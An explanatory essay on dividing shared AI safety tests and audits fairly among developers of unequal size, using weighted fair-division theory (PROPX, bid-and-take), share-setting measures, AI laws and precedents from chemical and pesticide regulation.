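# Dividing shared AI safety testing fairly among developers of unequal size and capability

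## The problem and the model used to study it

Companies that develop advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, and some also allow outside audits. Much of this work concerns a single company and its models, but some would be equally useful to several companies. For instance, a well-made set of hacking problems can measure the hacking skill of any company's model. Developers could avoid much duplicated work by agreeing to do such work once and share the results. They would also have to agree on how to divide it among companies that differ greatly in size and expertise.

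Economists and computer scientists study such decisions as problems of fair division. The field first dealt with things people want, such as an inheritance or a cake, but its methods also apply to burdens, which the literature calls chores. A chore is indivisible when one party must do all of it. In shared AI testing, the chores are safety tests and audits, the parties are developers, and each developer owes a fraction of the work that depends on its size. Keeping every load in line with that fraction can be expensive, because the cheapest arrangement assigns each test to the developer that can do it at the lowest cost, which may well be a small firm that owes very little.

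### Which tests developers can share

A common test suite is the plainest case of shared safety testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, lists suites that more than one company uses. Anthropic and xAI both ran their models on Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, and OpenAI and Meta both used MLE-Bench, in which a model enters machine-learning contests. Each company ran the suite on its own models, and a company is unlikely to let a competitor test a model that is still secret. Before the suite is run, though, one developer could write the tasks, check the answers, and replace tasks that have leaked into training data for all of them. Meta, for example, had to keep the MLE-Bench contests out of its training data.

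Developers can also share a study of one hazard, if the study covers several companies' models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had access to a working lab for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with models finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly funded the trial, and all three developers could use the result without repeating it.

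The same trial illustrates why a test can be indivisible. It had only nine completions, so the researchers could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. They would probably have learned less from two half-sized trials run in two laboratories under two protocols. A single study also cannot cover every aspect of a hazard. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems on a screen instead of at a bench, and found that those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. Bench and screen tests measure different things, so a pool of shared tests could reasonably include both as separate items.

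Audits of other companies are a more doubtful candidate for sharing. Several developers may depend on one supplier, such as a data-centre operator that stores their models, and a single audit of its security would inform them all. But auditing a rival is awkward. Companies have tested each other's models, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to be independent third parties, free from commercial influence, which rules out competitors.

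Brundage and colleagues also describe a kind of audit that developers cannot share at all. It examines how a whole company uses its models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. The auditor needs non-public material, including model internals, training details, governance records and interviews with staff. Google would learn little about its own safety from such an audit of OpenAI. Some of the findings can also become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes its systems.

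Developers who can share a test may not be free to share everything they learn from it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes three tiers of information from biological safety evaluations: public, restricted to trusted expert networks, and private. A developer outside the trusted network might have to repeat a test that a competitor had already done.

### How developers arrange testing at the end of 2026

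On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), each company should run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The commitments are voluntary and create no new regulatory requirements.

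The accord had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls should, among other things, keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

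So each company hires its own auditor, which fits how the business already worked. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators almost always negotiate confidential contracts with one developer at a time, and that they get their money from philanthropy and the developers. The researchers mention alternatives, including an industry-wide levy, but recommend none in particular. A levy would divide the cost of testing without settling who does it.

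Safety evaluators are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that nonprofits and government institutes together have perhaps a few hundred specialised full-time staff. If every leading developer asked for the most demanding kind of audit, these organisations could not do them all at once. The practical case for sharing a test is that evaluators do the work once, instead of repeating it for each of six companies that commission it separately.

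The accord could lead to a division of shared testing, since its signatories also agreed to meet regularly and establish common standards. But the sources consulted describe no scheme, working or proposed, that assigns safety tests to developers by formula, so for now the subject is an application of fair-division theory developed with other uses in mind. Aziz and Li (2026), in *On the Incompatibility of Weighted PROPX and Pareto Optimality for Indivisible Chores*, mention employees with different job descriptions, university staff with different teaching duties, and countries with different responsibilities for cutting carbon emissions. The closest parallel is probably in *Proportional and Pareto-Optimal Allocation of Chores with Subsidy* (2025), whose examples include environmental protection that governments or industries must divide among themselves. The theorems hold for any kind of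 chore, but their assumptions may not suit AI testing.

### Developers, tests, costs and shares

*Almost (Weighted) Proportional Allocations for Indivisible Chores* (Li, Li and Wu, 2021) sets out the model in the form that Aziz and Li still use. The model has n developers and a set M of m tests, and each test goes to exactly one developer. An allocation sorts all the tests into bundles X_1, ..., X_n, where X_i contains the tests that developer i does. A bundle may be empty.

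Developer i bears a cost c_i(t) for doing test t. This cost can include money, staff time or any other burden that can be put on a single scale. Costs are additive, so the cost of a bundle, c_i(X_i), is the sum of the costs of the tests in it. This keeps the arithmetic simple but ignores any saving from, say, running two biology studies in the same laboratory.

Each developer also has an obligation share s_i, the fraction of all the work that it ought to do, and the shares sum to 1. Papers often call this share a "weight". Suksompong notes in *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Items* that a larger weight entitles a person to more when goods are being divided, but obliges them to do more when chores are.

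The basic standard of fairness is weighted proportionality. An allocation meets it if, for every developer i,

c_i(X_i) ≤ s_i × c_i(M).

The left side is the cost of the tests the developer does. The right side is in effect the developer's limit, which is its share multiplied by what all the tests would cost it. A developer with a share of 0.3 that would need 200 staff-weeks to do all the tests has a limit of 60 staff-weeks. Both sides use that developer's own costs, so nobody has to decide how a week at one company compares with a week at another.

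In this inequality, size determines a developer's share and capability determines its costs. Turning size into a numerical share requires a further rule, because legal thresholds based on revenue or computing power only separate developers with a duty from those without one. A developer that is good at a test has a lower cost for it, and a large company may be worse at a test than a start-up that specialises in it. Combining size and capability into a single measure of strength would therefore give the start-up a larger obligation simply because it was skilled.

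Theorists usually normalise the costs, which means rescaling them so that doing every test would cost each developer the same total, 1 or 100. For proportionality this is harmless, as both sides of the inequality grow or shrink by the same factor. It does affect sums taken across developers, and one such sum matters a great deal. The total cost of an allocation (Li and colleagues call it the social cost) is what all the developers bear together:

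c_1(X_1) + c_2(X_2) + ... + c_n(X_n).

The efficient allocation minimizes the total cost by giving each test to the developer with the lowest cost for it. Theorists measure the price of fairness by comparing this minimum with the lowest total cost of any fair allocation.

If one developer needs twice as much money as another for every test, the two have identical costs after normalisation. The efficient allocation can then give a test to either of them, even though one would spend twice as much on it. Normalisation preserves only comparative strength, meaning how hard each test is for a developer relative to the other tests. A planner who cared only about the industry's total spending in dollars would not normalise the costs.

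Pareto optimality is a weaker standard of efficiency that doesn't require adding up costs across developers. An allocation is Pareto optimal when no other allocation makes one developer better off without making another worse off. The efficient allocation is always Pareto optimal, because a change that helped one developer and hurt nobody would lower the total cost below its minimum. Pareto optimality rules out waste but not unfairness, so many bad allocations also meet the standard. For example, if each test costs every developer something, giving all the tests to one developer is Pareto optimal, because relieving that developer of any test would burden another who has none.

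### Why exact proportionality can fail

Weighted proportionality cannot be met when there is only one test and two developers. Whoever does the test bears 100 per cent of what all the testing would cost it, but its limit is lower because the other developer also has a share. With equal shares, the limit is 50 per cent. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the larger developer would exceed its limit of 90 per cent, and the smaller one would exceed its limit of 10 per cent by far more. Li and colleagues use the one-item case to explain why the field needs approximate notions of fairness.

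More tests do not necessarily help. Suppose six tests all cost the same, and three developers have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In proportion to their shares, they should do 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6 tests. Nobody can do a fraction of a test, so to stay within their limits they can do at most three, one and none, which leaves two tests that nobody can take. With ten identical tests, the same developers would do six, three and one, which matches their shares exactly. Suksompong classes the case of identical items as apportionment, the old problem of giving parties whole seats in a parliament, which involves the same rounding difficulty. When tests differ in cost, there are more combinations to try, and the shares alone do not determine whether any of them fits.

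### The running example

The example below has three invented developers and six tests. Developer A is large, B is medium-sized and C is small. The test costs are scaled to total 100, so each developer's limit is its share times 100.

| Developer | Share | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 | t6 | All tests | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 100 | 60 |
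| B | 0.3 | 34 | 26 | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 100 | 30 |
| C | 0.1 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

All three developers rank the tests in the same order, from t1 as the most burdensome to t6 as the least, which Li and colleagues call an identically ordered instance. But A finds the largest test six times as burdensome as the smallest, while C finds it little more than twice as burdensome. C could be a small specialist firm that already owns the equipment for large studies.

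To find the efficient allocation, take the lowest number in each test's column. C has it for t1 and t2 (22 and 20), B for t3 and t4 (15 and 10), and A for t5 and t6 (8 and 5). The total cost is 80. Now compare the loads with the limits:

| Developer | Tests | Cost borne | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | t5, t6 | 13 | 60 |
| B | t3, t4 | 25 | 30 |
| C | t1, t2 | 42 | 10 |

The smallest developer bears more than half of the total, over four times its share. A, which has the largest share, gets only the two smallest tests. The allocation can differ this much from the shares because it was found without using them. If the shares had been 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C, the same allocation would have satisfied weighted proportionality exactly.

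Pareto optimality does not keep C's cost within its limit here. Suppose A did t1, B did t2, t3 and t4, and C did t5 and t6. A's cost would be 30 and C's would be 24. If A and C traded bundles, A's cost would drop to 13 and C's to 22, with no change for B, so the original allocation was not Pareto optimal. But the trade gives the largest test to C, the smallest developer, and C's cost is more than double its limit both before and after.

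If the tests were divisible, the developers could share them fairly by splitting each one 60 to 30 to 10, which would put each developer exactly at its limit. But if each test must go to a single developer, no allocation keeps all three within their limits, as checking the cases shows.

A has to do t1, because it would require 34 from B, whose limit is 30, and 22 from C, whose limit is 10. That uses 30 of A's 60. The only test C can do is t6, which would use exactly its limit of 10. A and B must therefore do t2, t3, t4 and t5 between them, and either of them might do t2.

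- If A does t2, its cost rises to 55. The 5 that remain are too little for t3, t4 or t5, so B has to do all three, at a cost of 15 + 10 + 9 = 34. B's limit is 30.
- If B does t2, it bears 26 and has 4 left, which is less than any other test would cost it. A then has to do t3, t4 and t5 on top of t1, at a cost of 30 + 20 + 12 + 8 = 70. A's limit is 60.

Both branches fail, whoever does t6, but not by much. If A does t1, t2 and t5, B does t3 and t4, and C does t6, their costs are 63, 25 and 10. A then exceeds its limit by 3, while B and C stay within theirs. Every allocation of the six tests puts at least one developer over its limit by 3 or more. The total cost of the allocation above is 98, compared with 80 for the efficient allocation.

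## How a developer's size becomes its share of the work

The three developers' shares in the running example, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, are assumptions. Theorists can assume shares because their results hold for any shares that sum to 1. Developers who want to pool real tests have to choose something to measure, such as revenue or computing power, and agree on why it should count.

### Measures and the principles behind them

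One principle is ability to pay, under which a company with more money should do more because the work is less of a burden to it. Revenue is the obvious measure, and spending on AI development is another. A second principle, known in environmental law as "polluter pays", makes those who create a hazard responsible for examining it. Shares could then be based on the computing power ("compute") a developer uses to train its models, what those models can do, or a direct assessment of the risk they pose. A third principle is that whoever benefits from a result should contribute to it. The number of users is a plausible measure here, since a developer with many users has a lot to lose from a danger it failed to notice.

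The capability of a developer's models, which could raise its share, is separate from its skill at testing, which lowers its costs.

Once the developers have chosen a measure x, the simplest rule divides each developer's figure by the total:

s_i = x_i / (x_1 + x_2 + ... + x_n).

The table applies the rule to developers A, B and C from the running example, with invented figures for each measure. C earns little, but it publishes its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can therefore remove the safeguards, so the imaginary risk assessors give C the most points.

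| Measure | A | B | C | Shares of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue ($ billion) | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Training compute in the past year (10^26 operations) | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |
| Users (millions) | 700 | 280 | 20 | 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 |
| Model capability (benchmark score) | 72 | 80 | 48 | 0.36, 0.40, 0.24 |
| Assessed risk (points) | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 |

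Basing shares on assessed risk instead of users makes C's share 25 times as large. The measure also affects whether a fair allocation exists. With revenue shares, which the running example uses, there is none. With user shares, there is a fair allocation in which A does t1, t2, t5 and t6 at a cost of 68 against a limit of 70, B does t3 and t4 at a cost of 25 against a limit of 28, and C does nothing, because its cheapest test would cost it 10 and its limit is 2. With risk shares, the efficient allocation is already fair. The choice of measure probably matters more for C than the choice of algorithm.

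Developers who disagree about principles could average two measures. Giving equal weight to revenue and assessed risk would produce shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The developers would then argue about the weights instead, but they would do so openly.

### What can go wrong with each measure

California's AI safety law includes criteria that would also help in choosing a measure for dividing testing work among developers. Each year, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which companies the law covers. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider whether companies can tell in advance if a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A measure that sets shares of work should also be hard to manipulate and reasonably stable, and it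 should not reward bad behaviour.

Revenue is fairly simple to use and verify, because companies already keep accounts and auditors check them. Under a proportional rule, a company can't reduce its share of the work by splitting in two, since the halves' shares add up to the original share. Splitting would help if the rule exempted companies below a minimum size, so AI laws generally count a company's affiliates as part of it.

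The more serious difficulty is deciding which revenue to count. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so a formula based on total revenue would give it a huge share of the testing even if its models were no more dangerous than those of a company that sells only AI. Counting only AI revenue would be fairer, but Google would have to decide how much of its search income comes from AI and would have a reason to keep the figure low. Either formula would also assign little testing to a developer that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing.

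Measuring size by development spending would include that developer, but it can discourage spending on safety. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, uses AI-related spending as part of its test of size, and it counts money for security and evaluation as well as for training (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The spending counts however a company books it, which makes accounting tricks harder. But if a testing pool used the same figure to set shares, a developer that spent more on safety would owe more shared testing the following year. A pool could avoid this by leaving out safety spending, though developers would then have a reason to label ordinary research as safety work.

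Training compute is useful as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it works less well than it once did. As Brundage and colleagues explain, early rules focused on pre-training, the first and formerly dominant stage of building a language model. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and the compute a model uses while it answers have since become more important. A formula that counted only pre-training would give developers a reason to shift their effort to the other two. Training compute also fluctuates. A developer that trains one enormous model every two years would have a large share one year and a small one the next, even though its old model remained in use throughout.

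User numbers are easy to inflate or deflate by changing whether they include occasional visitors or people who reach the model through another company's app. They also exclude models used only inside a company, so a developer could run a very dangerous system with no outside users and be assigned none of the testing.

Capability is closer than size to what safety testers care about. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose capabilities are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. They acknowledge that cruder measures are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Some specialised systems may also be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

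Another problem with basing shares on benchmark scores is that the scores have no natural zero. In the table, C's score of 48 out of a combined 200 gives it a share of 0.24. Suppose the developers decide to count only points above 40, the score of an older model that nobody worries about. The scores become 32, 40 and 8, and C's share drops to 0.10, although no model has changed. Revenue doesn't have this problem, since earning nothing is a real zero and $10 billion is twice $5 billion. A developer could also hold its model back on the benchmark to reduce its share.

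Basing shares on assessed risk offers the best incentive in principle, because a developer that made its models safer would owe less work. But the assessment depends partly on safety tests, so a developer that looked hard for problems and reported them would appear riskier than one that avoided looking. Independent assessors reduce this danger if they examine every developer equally closely, which is expensive. They would also need to finish before anyone knew the shares.

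No measure passes every test, but revenue from AI, averaged over several years, is probably the most practical starting point, with an adjustment for risk if the developers trust an outside body to make it. Averaging is worthwhile because the industry changes quickly. If C's revenue doubled from $5 billion to $10 billion while A's and B's stayed the same, C's share would rise from 0.10 to about 0.18 in one year.

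### How AI law separates large developers from small ones

California's law, SB 53, has two thresholds. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, but not the compute a model uses to answer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis, records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million in response to opponents' concerns, and that they also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

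New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that an earlier version defined large developers by compute, while the amended one uses revenue. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must register by that date, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened.

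Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and normally report every three months on the dangers of using their models internally. In its opening findings, the legislature asks developers to take care in proportion to the scale of foreseeable risks, but the Act identifies large developers by revenue, which measures ability to pay.

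The RAISE Act also comes closest among these laws to assigning each developer a share of an obligation. Large developers must pay for the office that administers the law, and the financial services department is to charge them "in pro rata shares", but the Act doesn't define what the shares are proportional to. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* points out that this fee was missing from earlier versions of the bill and from California's law.

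The omission matters because the choice of formula can more than triple a developer's bill. Suppose the office cost $10 million a year and A, B and C were the only large developers. Equal shares would cost each of them about $3.3 million. Shares based on revenue would cost A $6 million, B $3 million and C $1 million, while shares based on training compute would cost A and B $4 million each and C $2 million. The office has the power to make rules, so it can choose a formula without a new law.

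The EU classifies models instead of companies. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models* reproduces the test. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of business customers and other users, so the EU combines several of the measures in the table above.

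The Commission can change the compute threshold, which has quickly become outdated. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the figure dated from 2023, that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules began on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that these include fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, so size does affect the penalty for breaking the rules.

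The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of systemic-risk models. Brundage and colleagues note that it requires signatories to have outsiders evaluate their models, at least when they can find qualified evaluators. A small company that trains one very capable model can therefore face the same kind of testing duty as a large one.

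The FRONTIER Act would draw finer distinctions in the United States. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a large developer would need revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI-related spending over the preceding 36 months. A very large developer would need revenues above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit, and very large ones would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess their risks continuously. Because the revenue threshold for large developers is low relative to the spending threshold, the category would include a company that had spent heavily on its models before selling much.

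Even three tiers don't determine each developer's numerical share. In the example, A, B and C all earn well over $500 million, so if each has trained a frontier model, California and New York put them in the same class, although A earns six times as much as C. Thresholds also make a developer's duties increase abruptly. A frontier developer with revenues of $499 million has none of the extra duties of a large one, but another $2 million in sales would impose them all at once. Under a proportional formula, a slightly larger company owes slightly more.

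### How other fields divide the cost of testing and oversight

Chemical companies have shared safety tests for decades, partly because regulators want to avoid repeating experiments on animals. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, companies that register the same substance must share certain data. Implementing Regulation 2016/9 requires them to itemise the costs and agree on a way to divide them that is fair and transparent. A company need pay only for information that it needs for its own registration. If the companies cannot agree on a formula, each pays an equal share:

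payment = cost of the study / number of companies that need it.

Under a fairly pure form of the benefit principle, three companies that need the same €300,000 study would each pay €100,000. A company's size affects what it pays only indirectly, because companies that make or import more of a substance have to supply more data and so need more of the studies.

REACH also has a rule for who carries out a new study. One company does the whole study on behalf of all those that need it, and the others contribute to the cost. If they cannot agree on which company should do it, the European Chemicals Agency chooses. AI developers that do less testing could likewise make up the difference with money.

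The United States relies more on size. Part 791 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers disputes over who should reimburse a company that tested a chemical for others. In general, company x owes

R_x = C × V_x / V_t,

where C is the cost of the test, V_x is the amount of the chemical that the company made or imported, and V_t is the total for all the companies. A company responsible for 60 per cent of the volume would owe $600,000 of a $1 million test. The count starts a year before the government finalises the testing requirement and runs to the latest available data, so a company gains little by cutting production for a few months.

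The hearing officer presumes that the formula is fair but may depart from it, for example because one company's product exposes people to more of the chemical or because the payment would damage a company's competitive position. AI developers could copy this arrangement, using a simple measure in most cases and giving someone the authority to adjust the result when it is clearly a poor guide to risk. But AI has no unit as uniform as a tonne of a given chemical, and even a count of users or queries would treat very different models alike.

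Financial auditing offers a formula for funding an overseer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies, and it gets most of its money from the audited companies and from securities brokers. It divides the companies' part of the bill by stock-market value:

company's fee = companies' part of the bill × company's market value / market value of all paying companies.

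The board averages each company's value over the year, which smooths out swings in the share price, and charges very small companies nothing. It counts investment funds at a tenth of their value, a rough correction for the lighter oversight they need because their audits tend to be simpler. The formula divides only money, so the board never has to match an inspection to a company's share.

EU pesticide reviews are the closest parallel to assigning whole tests. Approval of a pesticide's active ingredient expires after some years, and the EU must reassess the evidence before renewing it. The Commission assigns each ingredient to one member state, called the rapporteur, which studies the file and writes the draft assessment. A second state assists, and the European Food Safety Authority organises a review by the others. One aim of Implementing Regulation 686/2012, which assigned a large batch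 of ingredients, is a balanced division of work between member states. The regulation is mainly a list of ingredients and the states responsible for each, and it contains no formula for turning a country's size into a number of files.

Member states may charge applicants fees for this work, which eases the burden. But dividing the files fairly does little good if a country lacks the toxicologists to review them. Reviews often run late, and in its 2020 evaluation of the pesticide rules the Commission attributed much of the delay to staff shortages in national authorities.

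In 2019 the European Commission appointed France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden to assess the weedkiller glyphosate together, because the file involved too much work for the usual system. Tests that look indivisible may therefore be divisible if several parties are willing to take on the extra work of coordinating. A pool of AI developers could similarly share a test that exceeded every member's limit.

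These precedents support using a measure that companies already record, averaged over time. They give less support to any one principle for setting shares. REACH defaults to equal payment among those who need the data, American chemical law bases shares on production, and the PCAOB bases them on market value. Only the pesticide system routinely assigns whole tasks across a large group, and it relies on negotiation and judgement where fair-division theory would use s_i.

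### What happens without a rule

Developers could also do without a formula and let each company do as much shared testing as it likes. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) why this tends to burden the largest member. They were writing about NATO, whose members all benefit when any one of them strengthens the common defence. A large country has more to protect, so it has a reason to keep spending after a small one has stopped. Its spending then provides most of the defence the small country wants.

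This could work for AI tests as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose every test costs $10 million, whoever runs it, and every developer can use the results. The first test is worth $60 million to the industry, and the next five are worth $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $12 million. Developer A receives 60 per cent of each benefit, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent.

A gains $12 million from the fifth test, so it is willing to do all of the first five. It would gain only $7.2 million from the sixth, which costs $10 million, so it stops at five. B would have done three tests if it had been alone, but the sixth is worth only $3.6 million to it, and C would gain even less. Without rules, the division is unfair, because A does all the testing and gets 60 per cent of the benefit. There is also too little testing, because nobody does the sixth test even though it would be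 worth $12 million to the industry.

Olson and Zeckhauser checked their theory against NATO figures for 1964. Countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger fraction of their income on defence, with a rank correlation of about 0.49 (1 would mean a perfect match between the two rankings). They didn't find this pattern in NATO's shared infrastructure, such as airfields and pipelines, for which members had negotiated fixed percentages of the cost. The comparison supports using agreed shares, though it covers only one alliance and about a dozen countries.

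Later research suggests the original result is less general than it first appeared. Todd Sandler and John Forbes argued in *Burden Sharing, Strategy, and the Design of NATO* (1980) that military spending also brings a country benefits that its allies don't share, such as protection of its own coast. When these private benefits are large, small countries have more reason to pay for their own defense. Sandler and Forbes found that the link between size and burden weakened after the mid-1960s, when NATO began to rely less on the American nuclear deterrent and more on conventional forces. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer found in *Free-Riding in Alliances* (2015) that many of America's allies did free-ride, but that the smallest did not free-ride the most.

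How much of this applies to AI depends on who benefits from a test. A published study of whether models help people make viruses is useful to every developer, so each has a strong incentive to wait for someone else to do it. A company that builds a hacking test also trains its own staff and may find weaknesses in its own model before anyone else does, which gives even a small developer a reason to take part. Costs also matter, because Olson and Zeckhauser's argument works most simply when everyone can do the job at the same cost, and in the running example C can do the two largest tests most cheaply. The pressure on A to volunteer would then compete with pressure on C to do what it is good at, and without agreed shares C would have no principled basis for limiting its work.

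## Keeping each developer near its proportional share

As the running example shows, it may be impossible to keep every developer within its limit, which is its proportional share of what it would spend to run all the tests itself. Theorists therefore let a developer exceed its limit if removing one of its tests would bring it back under. This standard has two versions, which differ in which test is removed.

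### Two ways to relax the limit

Weighted proportionality up to one item, or weighted PROP1, is the more lenient version. For every developer i that does any tests, there must be some test t in its bundle X_i such that

c_i(X_i) − c_i(t) ≤ s_i × c_i(M).

Removing the most costly test helps most, so that is the only one worth checking.

Weighted proportionality up to any item, or weighted PROPX, requires the same inequality to hold whichever test is removed from the bundle. It is enough to check the least burdensome test, since removing it reduces the developer's workload least. A developer that does only one test always meets both standards, because removing that test leaves it with no work.

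The difference matters for C, whose limit is 10. Suppose C does t1 and t6, A does t2 and t3, and B does t4 and t5. A and B are within their limits, but C bears 32. This allocation satisfies weighted PROP1 because C would bear 10 without t1, but it fails weighted PROPX because C would still bear 22 without t6. Under weighted PROPX, C can never do two tests, because any pair includes one that costs it more than 10. The efficient allocation, in which C does t1 and t2, fails even weighted PROP1, since C would bear 20 without t1.

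Weighted PROPX also restricts how far a developer with several tests can exceed its limit. If a developer does k tests, the k − 1 largest must together cost no more than its limit, and the smallest costs no more than the average of the others. The developer's total cost is therefore at most k/(k − 1) times its limit, which is twice the limit for two tests and 1.5 times for three. The main weakness of weighted PROPX is that it sets no such bound for a developer with a single test, however much that test costs.

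### Why PROPX is always possible for tests but not for goods

PROPX requires goods to be divided so that each person would reach a proportional share if given any one additional good, even the least valuable. *A polynomial-time algorithm for computing a Pareto optimal and almost proportional allocation* (Aziz, Moulin and Sandomirskiy, 2019) gives an example with five goods in which this is impossible. Three people with equal claims all value four of the goods at 3 each and the fifth at 1. The total is 13, so each person's proportional share is 4⅓.

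If someone gets none of the large goods, they have at most 1, and one more good brings their total to at most 4. Otherwise one person has two large goods and the other two have one each. At least one of those two doesn't have the small good. That person has 3, and adding the small good makes 4, which is still too little.

Suppose the same numbers are the costs of five tests, and three developers have equal shares. One developer does two large tests, another does a large test and the small one, and the third does the remaining large test. Only the first developer exceeds the limit of 4⅓. Its tests cost 6, and removing either one leaves 3, so the allocation is PROPX.

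With goods, the smallest one a person lacks may be too small to close the gap. Whoever assigns tests can start with the largest and stop giving a developer more as soon as it exceeds its limit. The last test the developer received is then its smallest, and the developer was within its limit without that test. Aziz, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Almost Proportional Allocations of Indivisible Chores*, credit Hervé Moulin with the first proof that a PROPX allocation of chores always exists. Li and colleagues proved it for unequal shares using an algorithm called bid-and-take.

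A somewhat stronger standard, EFX (envy-freeness up to any item), cannot always be met. It requires that, after any one of a developer's tests is removed, the rest burden it no more than any other developer's tests would. With equal shares, every EFX allocation is PROPX. He and Tao (2026) proved in *EFX for Additive Chores* that, for every number of parties from four up, some cases have no EFX allocation.

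### The bid-and-take algorithm

Assume for now that all developers rank the tests in the same order, as A, B and C do, and that each developer's costs total 100. Bid-and-take then works as follows:

1. Make every developer active.
2. Take the most costly test that remains.
3. Give it to the active developer with the lowest cost for it.
4. If that developer's total cost now exceeds its limit, retire it, so that it gets no more tests.
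5. Return to step 2 until no tests remain.

In the running example, the limits are 60 for A, 30 for B and 10 for C.

| Test | Costs to active developers | Goes to | That developer's load |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | A 30, B 34, C 22 | C | 22 (C retires) |
| t2 | A 25, B 26 | A | 25 |
| t3 | A 20, B 15 | B | 15 |
| t4 | A 12, B 10 | B | 25 |
| t5 | A 8, B 9 | A | 33 |
| t6 | A 5, B 6 | A | 38 |

A finishes with t2, t5 and t6 at a cost of 38, B with t3 and t4 at 25, and C with t1 at 22. This allocation satisfies weighted PROPX, because A and B are within their limits and C does only one test. But most people would probably not call it fair to C, the smallest developer, which does the largest test and bears 2.2 times its limit while A uses less than two-thirds of its own.

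The algorithm checks a developer's limit only after giving that developer a test. If C's share were 0.01 and B's were 0.39, the algorithm would assign the tests the same way. C would then bear 22 times its limit, and the allocation would still be weighted PROPX.

The standard doesn't require such a result. It also allows an allocation where A does t1, t2 and t5, B does t3 and t4, and C does only t6. A is then 3 over its limit, but it would bear only 55 without t5. Bid-and-take doesn't produce this allocation because it gives each test to the active developer with the lowest cost for that test, which results in a total cost of 85 instead of 98. Developers who want to protect C need a further requirement. One candidate is the weighted maximin share, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that weighted PROPX gives no good guarantee on it.

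### Why the active developers never run out

Bid-and-take would fail if every developer retired while tests remained. Li and colleagues prove that this cannot happen. Their proof starts from a fact about any developer i that is still active: another developer's tests would cost i at least as much as they cost the developer doing them. In symbols, for every other developer j,

c_i(X_j) ≥ c_j(X_j).

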